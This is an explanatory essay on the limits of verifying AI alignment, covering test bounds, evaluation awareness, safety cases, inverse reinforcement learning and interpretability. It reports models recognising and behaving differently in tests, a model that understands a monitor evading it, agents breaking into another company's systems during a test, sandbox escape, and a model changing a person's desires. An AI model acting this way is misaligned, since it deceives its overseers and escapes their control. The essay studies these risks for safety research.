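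Conditions can also change after testing. For example, OpenAI let some employees use a model trained for long-running tasks, and they saw failures that its existing tests had not captured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access. This is good practice, but the new tests are based on the failures that employees happened to encounter. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) proposes statistical bounds for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, but warns against treating the bounds as unconditional safety claims because they depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

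Some situations are too dangerous to stage as tests, such as Arvan's example of a model with power over humanity. With no test results from that situation, a developer can't rule out any failure rate, even 100%. The developer can approach such a situation in steps, for example by letting a model advise the operators of one power station before it controls anything. But each step provides evidence about the next only if the two are similar, and the step at which people could no longer take back control differs from all the earlier ones. The developer can instead simulate the situation, but this works only if the model behaves in the simulation as it would in reality.

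### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had increased during one experimental training run. The rate at which the model's written reasoning mentioned a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger rise, from 20% to 80%, which Anthropic reported over the training of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model.

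These figures count only what models write down. Models that don't reason in writing before they answer mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they may still recognise them. *EvalDetectBench* measures this ability directly. It gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large companies in the study scored higher than that company's older ones. Because the models were asked, the scores don't measure how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

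Evaluation awareness is a problem for the rule of three because the tester no longer samples the behaviour that users will meet. Take the worst case, a model that never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction r of the tests, only the other (1 − r)n tests are evidence about real use, and the bound becomes

3 / [(1 − r)n].

If the model recognises 20.6% of 10,000 clean tests, the bound rises only from 0.03% to 0.038%. If it recognises 80%, the bound is 0.15%, and if it recognises all of them, there is no bound. Even this correction is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests the model recognises are otherwise like the rest, and a staged opportunity to seize power is probably easier to recognise than a question about cooking. The tester also doesn't know r, the share of tests recognised, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

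A model that recognises a simulation may behave badly in it because it infers that nothing there has real consequences. But there is evidence that knowledge of tests can make models look safer. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and others in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks.

Some testers try to correct for this by using real conversations as tests. They remove the last answer and have the new model write its own, but the earlier answers still carry traces of the model that wrote them. *EvalDetectBench* found that these traces affected how test-like a conversation seemed, even after the new model had replaced the last nine messages. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also weaken the activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Several groups have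 found that it does, but this doesn't show that the intervention removed all recognition. Penalising a model for writing that it is in a test could remove the words and leave the recognition, which would make r even harder to estimate.

### Recovering a whole network from its answers

Under strong assumptions, a few answers can determine a model's entire function. The best-understood cases are networks of ReLU neurons, which multiply their inputs by weights, add a constant, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one input and one such neuron:

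f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 4).

Someone who knows that the network has this form, but doesn't know the three numbers, asks for the outputs at x = 10 and x = 11 and gets 48 and 54. The output rises by 6 for each unit of x, so the sloping part must start at x = 2. She now knows that f(x) = 6 × max(0, x − 2) for every x, including x = 1,000,000. She can't tell whether the original weights were 3 and 2 or 6 and 1, but both give the same function. Changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged are called symmetries. Knowing the form lets her rule out every rival like quus, which no number of examples could do alone.

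A larger ReLU network has many such kinks, each at a point where some neuron switches on or off. In 2020 Rolnick and Kording used the kinks to recover the weights of small networks from their outputs, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons. The same year, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov published a related method and used about three million queries to recover a handwritten-digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters.

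Learning theory gives a more general account of how many queries are enough. Suppose that the model's function is one of N candidates. A candidate that disagrees with the model on more than a fraction ε of inputs has less than a (1 − ε)ᵐ chance of matching it on m random ones. Adding up this chance over all the candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that still fits agrees with the model on all but a fraction ε of inputs, provided that

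m ≥ [ln N + ln(1/δ)] / ε.

With N = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula reduces to the rule of three. With a thousand candidates, about 9,900 queries are enough for 99.9% agreement. But a trillion weights allow up to 2 to the power of 10¹³ candidates, for which the formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁵ queries. At a billion queries a day, that would take about 19,000 years.

This number is enough, but a smaller one may be too, because training might make most of those candidates very unlikely. Even so, agreement on 99.9% of inputs would not rule out a model that misbehaves on a single secret prompt. If the candidates include one such model for every prompt of 100 word fragments, a tester who sees only outputs may have to try nearly all 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts.

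The methods for ReLU networks don't work on language models either. They require tiny changes to numerical inputs and very precise measurements of the outputs, whereas a user of a language model sends discrete word fragments and usually gets words back. Many language models also use smooth functions, which have no kinks. Even if the methods worked, they would be of little use to the developer, who would have made an enormous number of queries to get a copy of weights that she already has and cannot read.

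### Arguing for a bounded risk

In other fields, such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers write a safety case and don't usually have to prove that a failure is impossible. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be defensible. A safety case can include mathematical proof where engineers have it, along with test results, limits on what the system can reach, and plans for responding when something goes wrong.

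For example, suppose a developer argues that her model attempts a harmful action in at most 0.03% of uses, that a monitor misses at most 1% of these attempts, and that a sandbox (a closed computing environment) fails to contain at most 1% of the missed attempts. Multiplying these gives at most 30 uncontained failures in a billion uses, while the bound from her tests alone was 300,000. If each figure is a 95% bound, all three hold with at least 85% probability.

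A critic can now challenge a particular step, for example by pointing out that the developer measured the monitor on clumsy attempts. A model that knows how the monitor works could evade it every time, which would raise the limit to 3,000 failures. This dispute is more productive than one about whether anyone can ever know what the model has learned, because both sides can say what evidence would settle it. If the behavioural evidence can't distinguish an honest model from one that is waiting for power, the developer can still base the case on what the model is able to reach rather than on how well it has behaved.

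OpenAI moved towards this approach after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before anyone continues training the most advanced models with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines cover training but not use. Mowshowitz doubted that they would be enough, but thought that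 following them fully would greatly improve on current practice.

By November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. This tests the containment against capable attackers, but a model with the goal of escaping later would have a reason not to reveal the best way out.

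Großmann's objection to "good enough" alignment also applies to safety cases. Rare failures add up over millions of uses, and a single failure can spread if a model copies itself to other systems. A developer's safety case therefore has to cover the number of uses and the damage from each failure, as well as the failure rate. Thirty failures in a billion uses may be acceptable if each is a mistaken refund, but not if each shuts down a power grid.

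## Can goals be inferred from behaviour?

A developer who knew what a model was trying to achieve could often predict what it would do in situations too dangerous to test. The mathematical study of inferring goals from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that collects the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

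Ng and Russell set out the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that many different rewards make the same policy optimal. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because none earns more than any other. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, this reward is therefore always a possible solution. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin.

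Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. A driver who earns two points for each safe mile drives the same way as one who earns one point. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer could resolve more of the ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. But this assumes that the agent always chooses the best action for its goals, which people don't do.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

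Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes:

p(R) = π.

For every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any reward.

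For example, suppose Anna can have cake or salad after lunch and always takes the cake. At least three accounts fit:

| Anna's planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

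The anti-rational planner is absurd as an account of a whole person, although many people do sometimes eat cake and regret it. The helper can't choose between the accounts by watching Anna for another year. Asking her won't settle it either, because her answer is another action that either account can explain.

This ambiguity is deeper than the one between Arvan's two rules. Those rules disagree after midnight, so some observation could distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and the three accounts of Anna still imply the same behaviour in every situation.

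Guessing the reward wrongly can lead to high regret, which is the difference between the best return available under the true reward and the return that a policy gets. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a helper who brings Anna salad when cake is worth 1 and salad −1 has a regret of 2, the worst possible. A helper who knows nothing about the reward can do no better than toss a coin, which in the worst case gives an expected regret of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Everitt and others that for any policy, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

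### Why simple explanations can be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account of behaviour picks out the wrong accounts. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates an account.

Any planner and reward that produce π together contain a description of π, because a short program can apply the planner to the reward. No account can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent account is hardly longer than the policy, since it adds only the instruction to ignore the reward. Another account is just as simple. Its reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else, and its planner always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. This account implies that Anna never makes a mistake, and that she wanted to make every typo she types.

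A believable account of Anna needs much more detail. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A believable planner has to include facts like this. It must also separate mistakes from unusual tastes, though people from different cultures disagree about which is which, and people even disagree with their own earlier judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that the believable account is longer than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture because proving it would require a formal definition of "believable", which nobody has.

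Their argument about reversed rewards doesn't need the conjecture. Take any account (p, R), reverse the sign of every reward, and let the new planner −p reverse the signs back before it plans. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The two minus signs add only a few bits to an account's length. If each extra bit halves an account's starting probability, a difference of ten bits would make one account about a thousand times more likely than its mirror image. But which of the two is shorter can depend on the programming language, much as with "green" and "grue". No later behaviour can correct badly chosen starting probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann also tried measures that count running time as well as length, and the problem remained.

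People infer one another's wishes every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that such knowledge is impossible. They take the agreement as evidence that people share further assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these assumptions normative, and hold that observation alone cannot supply them. This seems right, and it means the result proves that an assumption is necessary, but not how strong it has to be.

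### People's goals and models' goals

The theorem applies both to people, whose values a model should learn, and to models, whose goals a developer wants to know. It is a bigger problem for learning people's values. A model can imitate Anna using only her policy, but to do better than her, or to act for her where she has no experience, it also needs information about which of her choices were mistakes.

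The theorem assumes that the developer knows a model's complete policy, which she never will. If she knew the truthful assistant's complete policy, she would already know whether it would lie after gaining power, and naming its goal would add little. In practice, she has a limited sample of behaviour and wants to use the goal to predict the rest. Her prediction can be wrong even if the model is a competent planner, because the model may have learned a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

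The planner makes test results harder to interpret, as an experiment with a small language model illustrates. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave the model text maps of mazes and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. Perhaps the model had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, or perhaps its only goal was to reach the square and its planner wrongly treated the key as a means of getting there.

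Because people know roughly what dogs want, they can usually infer what a dog believes from its behaviour, such as whether it thinks there is food nearby. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), observers of a language model are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. If the model only produces text, they also have no separate actions to compare with its words. Software agents provide more evidence, because what an agent does can contradict what it writes.

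Looking inside a model can also help to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice calls a bet at poker against Bob. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and expect to lose because he is playing so confidently. A programmer who could read Alice's algorithm would see whether it called because it computed a high chance of winning or a low one. This works only if the algorithm's variables mean what their names suggest, and the same difficulty arises with a pattern of activity labelled "honesty". In the maze experiment, Arghal and colleagues reconstructed a coarse map from the model's internal activity and found that its moves were broadly consistent with that map. A move that looks pointless in the real maze may therefore make sense on the model's own map, in which case the model has a mistaken belief about the maze rather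 than the wrong goal.

### Which ambiguities change a decision

An observer can often do without the exact reward. As Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed, a learner may never recover an expert's reward and still perform nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and let g(R) be the decision that somebody wants to base on it. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

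f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Suppose Anna can also skip dessert. If she always takes the best option, her cake shows only that cake comes first, which is no use to a helper on a day when the cake has run out. Now suppose that she is noisily rational, meaning that she picks each option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If she takes cake 70% of the time, salad 20% and nothing 10%, then

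value of cake − value of salad = ln(70/20) ≈ 1.25,

value of salad − value of nothing = ln(20/10) ≈ 0.69.

Her lapses therefore reveal the whole ranking and how far apart the options are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves more generally that if an agent really is noisily rational in this way, the remaining ambiguity never changes the ranking of policies in the environment where the observer watched it.

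That guarantee doesn't hold in a new environment. Suppose a man books a beach holiday where the chance of sun is 50%. The trip is worth 5 to him if his reward is 10 for sun and 0 for rain, but also if it is 0 for sun and 10 for rain, so we can't tell from his booking which reward he has. At a resort with a 90% chance of sun, the trip would be worth 9 under the first reward and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the odds of outcomes change in this way, a reward that fits all the old behaviour can take essentially any value in the new situations. Skalse and Abate add that even a small change in the odds removes the guarantee.

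These results describe the worst case and depend on rewards that attach to outcomes as well as actions. An observer with good reason to think people prefer sun would still predict well, and one who watched the man choose among resorts with different weather could tell the two rewards apart. Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest combining data from several environments. This is harder when nobody has been in the new environment, such as a world in which a model controls the power supply.

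### How much rationality to assume

Skalse and Abate also worked out how wrong an observer can be about the planner and still draw the right conclusion. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will correctly identify the best policy for the person if the true planner takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. To get the full ranking of policies right, she can be wrong only about the amount of noise. An observer who assumes perfect rationality has no margin for error about the planner.

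The modest assumption that people usually choose what is best for them therefore rules out both the anti-rational and the indifferent Anna. But it is least safe when people most need help. If Anna eats cake every day against her own interest, an observer who makes this assumption will keep recommending cake.

Researchers have therefore tried to build more realistic planners. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes adding known biases by hand and learning the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report a study by Chan and others in which wrong planners led to large errors about the reward and better planners reduced them, which gives some hope for gradual improvement. But learning the planner and the reward together from the same behaviour brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022)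 assumes that someone who knows a person's planner and policy can deduce that person's reward. This holds for many planners, but an indifferent planner gives no information about the reward, even to an observer who knows the planner exactly.

A helper can also keep several possible rewards in mind. If she assigns a 90% probability to the rational Anna and 10% to the anti-rational one, bringing cake has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, against 0 for salad. The helper therefore brings cake, but her uncertainty gives her a reason to avoid irreversible actions, such as cancelling all future salads. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied a related helper, which acts for a person in a series of tasks and receives a demonstration whenever it surprises that person. Such corrections can teach a helper a lot if it assumes that they are sincere. Without that assumption, they are just more behaviour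 that both accounts predict equally well, so the probability stays at 90%.

Another reply is that goals are only useful summaries of behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people ascribe beliefs and desires to a system because this helps them predict it. Arghal and colleagues describe a measure by MacDermott and others that builds on this idea by scoring a supposed goal on how well it predicts what the system does. On this view, there is no hidden fact about whether an assistant values truth or values lies and always fails to get them. Both descriptions predict the same answers, and the first is easier to use. This reply is good when a developer only wants predictions, although some arguments about how common misaligned models are require goals in a stronger sense. It is a poor reply when applied to people, because Anna presumably cares which dessert arrives.

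### Does alignment have a target?

Even a perfect method of inferring goals needs a well-defined goal to infer. Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, because human values vary between people, conflict with one another and change over time. He distinguishes what the target should be from what people want and how their wants change.

Condorcet's paradox, from voting theory, shows how conflicting preferences can leave a group without a best target. For example, three people might have to decide whether an assistant should refuse questions about a disputed medical treatment, answer them with a warning, or answer them plainly.

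| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Refuse | Warn | Plain |
| Ben | Warn | Plain | Refuse |
| Cem | Plain | Refuse | Warn |

Among three people, one majority prefers refusing to warning, another prefers warning to answering plainly, and a third prefers answering plainly to refusing. Even if a model represented all three people's preferences exactly, a majority would prefer a different response to whichever one it chose.

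Großmann discusses a reply by Gabriel and Keeling (2025), who accept that people disagree and propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. He finds this more plausible than assuming one correct value system, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. The example supports him up to a point, because somebody has to choose the order of the votes, and the order affects the result. If the group first votes between refusing and warning, and then between the winner and answering plainly, it chooses a plain answer. If it first votes between warning and answering plainly, and then between the winner and refusing, it chooses to refuse.

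Once the group has agreed on an order, though, it has a definite target, and a tester can check the assistant against it. Countries set different speed limits and change them, yet a driver can still know whether she is speeding. Großmann's argument therefore shows only that there is no unique, permanent target, which leaves room for a well-defined one. A published set of principles would also satisfy his demand that alignment be judged as courts judge negligence, by what people could have known at the time. He writes that if an AI system had invented the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2000, its action might have counted as aligned then, and later harm from Transformers should not change that verdict.

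Großmann's point about change is harder to answer. He uses the term "performative target shift" for cases in which AI systems influence the values people use to judge them. For example, people who talk to AI systems every day may gradually become more willing to let them act on their own. The members of a fair process would already have talked to the assistants they were judging, so the assistants may have influenced their values.

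A model that tries to satisfy people could have a reason to change what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a model that can give a person new desires and assigns a small probability to those being what she really wants. Suppose that probability is 1%. If the model leaves her desires alone, it can satisfy them to a value of 10. If it changes them, the new desires are so easy to satisfy that the outcome is worth 100 by those desires and 9.5 by her original ones. The expected value of changing her desires is then 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 10.4, which is higher than the 10 from leaving them alone.

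The members of a fair process could adopt a rule against manipulation, but they would have to say how manipulation differs from persuasion. Armstrong and Mindermann tried to define the difference using regret, a measure of how badly a person's own policy serves her preferences. An action overrides her preferences if it puts her in a situation where her regret is high. By this definition, a model also overrides a person's preferences when it fails to make her perfectly rational. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet capture self-determination.

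## Do the weights settle which algorithm a model runs?

The weights determine which function a model computes, but they don't describe the algorithm it uses. An engineer who opens a calculator can usually tell whether it divides by long division or repeated subtraction. Whether researchers can do the same for a trained network depends partly on what they accept as a match between a network and an algorithm.

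### Taking a small network apart

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that compares two pairs of symbols. A slightly changed version takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It should answer "yes" if both pairs match or both differ, and "no" if only one pair matches. Its first layer has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

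h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

Let a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄. Then a is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they match, and b does the same for x₃ and x₄. Later neurons combine them into the output

y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

This is 0.01 if exactly one pair differs and 0 otherwise, so 0 means "yes".

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what changes. If a researcher holds h₁ at 0, the network fails to detect that x₁ and x₂ differ when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. That happens on 4 of the 16 possible inputs, so it still answers 12 correctly. If she holds both h₃ and h₄ at 0, it answers only 8 correctly, no better than guessing. But on inputs where x₃ = x₄, those two neurons are at 0 anyway, and the output depends only on the path through h₁ and h₂. Researchers call such a path a circuit, meaning a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. The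 circuit they find depends on the inputs they study.

Activation patching copies activity from one run into another. On the input 1, 1, 1, 1 both pairs match and the network answers "yes". On 0, 0, 1, 0 the last two inputs differ. If the researcher runs the network on 1, 1, 1, 1 but copies in h₃ and h₄ from the run on 0, 0, 1, 0, then a = 0 and b = 1, and the answer becomes "no". She already knew from ablation that h₃ and h₄ matter, and she can use patching to learn what information they carry.

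Causal abstraction extends this to test a whole algorithm. Suppose the researcher thinks the network compares x₁ with x₂, compares x₃ with x₄, and then checks whether the two results agree. She maps the comparison of x₃ with x₄ to the neurons h₃ and h₄. For every pair of inputs, she runs the algorithm on the first input but replaces the result of that comparison with its result on the second. She patches h₃ and h₄ in the network in the same way, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer. The share of pairs for which they do is called the interchange intervention accuracy. It is 100% here, and also 100% when she maps the comparison of x₁ with x₂ to h₁ and h₂.

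A rival algorithm could compare x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, and then check whether those results agree. When every input is 0 or 1, the two algorithms always give the same answer, so we can't tell them apart from outputs alone. But we can tell from the weights that the network can't be running the rival, because its first layer discards information the rival needs. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both leave all four neurons at 0, although x₁ equals x₃ only in the first.

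### Counting every explanation

That network was built by hand so that its neurons would be easy to read. Méloux and colleagues studied how far the weights narrow down the possible algorithms in trained networks, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They tested two strategies. "Where-then-what" looks for circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour on their own, then interprets each neuron in them as a logic gate such as "and" or "or". "What-then-where" starts from a candidate algorithm and uses patching to look for neurons that match its variables.

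Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained on "exclusive or". They found 85 circuits that each computed the function perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the neurons with perfect interchange accuracy. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

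These counts overstate the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another "exclusive or" network. In all of them, the two neurons in the first hidden layer compute "not both" and "neither". The interpretations differ in which neuron computes which, and in how later neurons combine the results. The same neuron counts as "not both" if the researcher sets the cut-off for reading its activity as 1 rather than 0 at −0.003, and as "neither" if she sets it at 0.321. The neuron's activity seems to have at least three levels, and the ambiguity arises because the method allows only two. The single description "this neuron's activity falls as more inputs are 1" would cover both readings.

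The total also counts an algorithm again each time it fits a different set of neurons. When Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas for "exclusive or" up to a certain depth on this second network, only four matched its internals. The weights therefore ruled out 52 algorithms that compute the right function, but didn't narrow the choice to one.

When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, then showed no clear change. A language model performs an enormous number of tasks, so it may also have fewer explanations. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale.

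### When the mapping does the work

Trained networks rarely keep a variable such as a in neurons of its own. Suppose one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b. Neither neuron alone shows whether x₁ and x₂ differ, but half the sum of the two activities is a. To patch a, a researcher converts the activities into a and b, replaces a, and converts back. *Distributed alignment search* automates this. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a method that rotates a layer's activity, swaps part of it between two runs and rotates it back, learning the rotation that makes the network best match the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on the pair task matched the pair-comparing algorithm only after such a rotation.

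Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible conversion is allowed, not just rotations, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed one after another, which is true of text, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. They also assume that each layer keeps every input distinct, and that every possible output can result from some activity in each layer.

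The conversion in the proof works like a huge table. Every input produces its own pattern of activity, so the table can list the values that the chosen algorithm would compute for each pattern. For every combination of values that a patch could create, it can also list a pattern that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Because the table itself contains the algorithm, a perfect match gives almost no information about the network. The theorem doesn't apply to the hand-built pair network, which doesn't keep its inputs distinct. That is also why the rival algorithm could be ruled out there. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly do keep their inputs distinct, if rounding is ignored.

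Their experiments show that training can find such conversions. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear conversion, this algorithm matched language models of 31 to 410 million parameters with 100% interchange accuracy when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. After full training, the match was worse for the two smallest models, which never learned the task. With a linear conversion, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the neurons' activities, interchange accuracy followed the largest model's progress through training much more closely.

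The flexible conversion had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that were not in the sentences used to fit it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect conversion exists for the inputs in question, but not that a conversion fitted to some inputs will work on others. A match that carries over to new names is much better evidence than one that doesn't. A researcher can also repeat her analysis on a network with random weights to see how much of the match comes from the conversion alone.

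### Restricting the conversion

Most researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear conversions, which are far too inflexible to hold a table of all inputs. This restriction is justified only if networks store information linearly. There is some reason to think they do. Each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activity before it, so it can use linearly stored information without further processing. Geiger and colleagues list linear variables that researchers have found in language models for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and several other tasks.

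This is only a tendency. Geiger and colleagues also describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction of activity and its position in the sequence as the distance along that direction. As of 2025, they knew of no large pretrained language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are not linear, and advise assuming linearity only where a researcher has reason to believe it holds for the features she wants to find. They call this a dilemma because a strict conversion may miss what the network does, while a loose one can find computations the network doesn't perform.

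The linear restriction doesn't remove the problem completely either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, with one extra neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. Nothing in the model reads this neuron. Suppose another direction in the same layer controls the verb, with −0.5 producing "is" and +0.5 producing "are". Then the relevant activity is

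"the man": (−1, −0.5), "the woman": (+1, −0.5).

A researcher then patches along the diagonal between the two directions. Copying the diagonal part of "the woman" into "the man" adds (1, 1), which moves "the man" to (0, +0.5), so the model continues it with "are". This makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, but that connection exists only because of the patch.

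The extra neuron is a thought experiment, but trained models may contain directions that track a property but are not used for the behaviour under study. The paper reports that distributed alignment search found such "parasite features" in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear conversions only slightly more flexible than rotations. So even when the conversion is linear, a high score under patching is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

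### Several circuits in one language model

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers search for alternative circuits instead. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They looked for sets of connections that still favour the right name when every other connection is set to zero. After finding one set, they penalised the search for choosing the same connections again. Out of about 32,500 connections in the model, they found one set of 1,158 and another of 1,289. Both sets got every answer right, and they shared only 96 connections.

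Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance. It is small, but twice the 46 or so that two random sets of those sizes would share. Repeated searches also suggest a common core. In 20 runs from different random starts, without the penalty, the same 20 connections turned up every time. Each run used only about 3% of the connections, so chance alone would almost never produce even one connection shared by all 20 runs.

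In further runs with the penalty, the same 11 connections appeared every time. These 11 achieved over 90% accuracy by themselves, and three of them achieved 86.7%. Chen and colleagues nonetheless argue that no connection is essential. Removing any one of the three left the full model's accuracy at 99.8% or better, and when they split the task by the order of the names, they found good circuits that avoided all three. But removing any two of the three cut the full model's accuracy to under 32%. These results suggest that the model has no single necessary circuit for this task, but some of its connections clearly matter much more than others.

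A stricter test again left fewer alternatives when Chen and colleagues used another search method. Circuits that only had to give the right name shared as little as 6.4% of their connections, while those that had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word shared at least 34%.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested individual neurons in three small models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. A demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, prompted the study. Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a larger Qwen model, which changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", and for each model kept the ones it answered correctly and with some confidence. This gave 32 cases across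 the three models.

For each case, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activity from the first step of the question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of the 32 cases. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

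These alternatives were much more common when the model's confidence was low. Yavuz measured confidence by the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and the intermediate one. At a gap of 4, the model assigns the right answer about 55 times the probability of the intermediate one.

| Gap between the two answers | Cases where the full group changed the answer | Cases with separate subsets that each did so |
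|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 or more | 13 | 4 |

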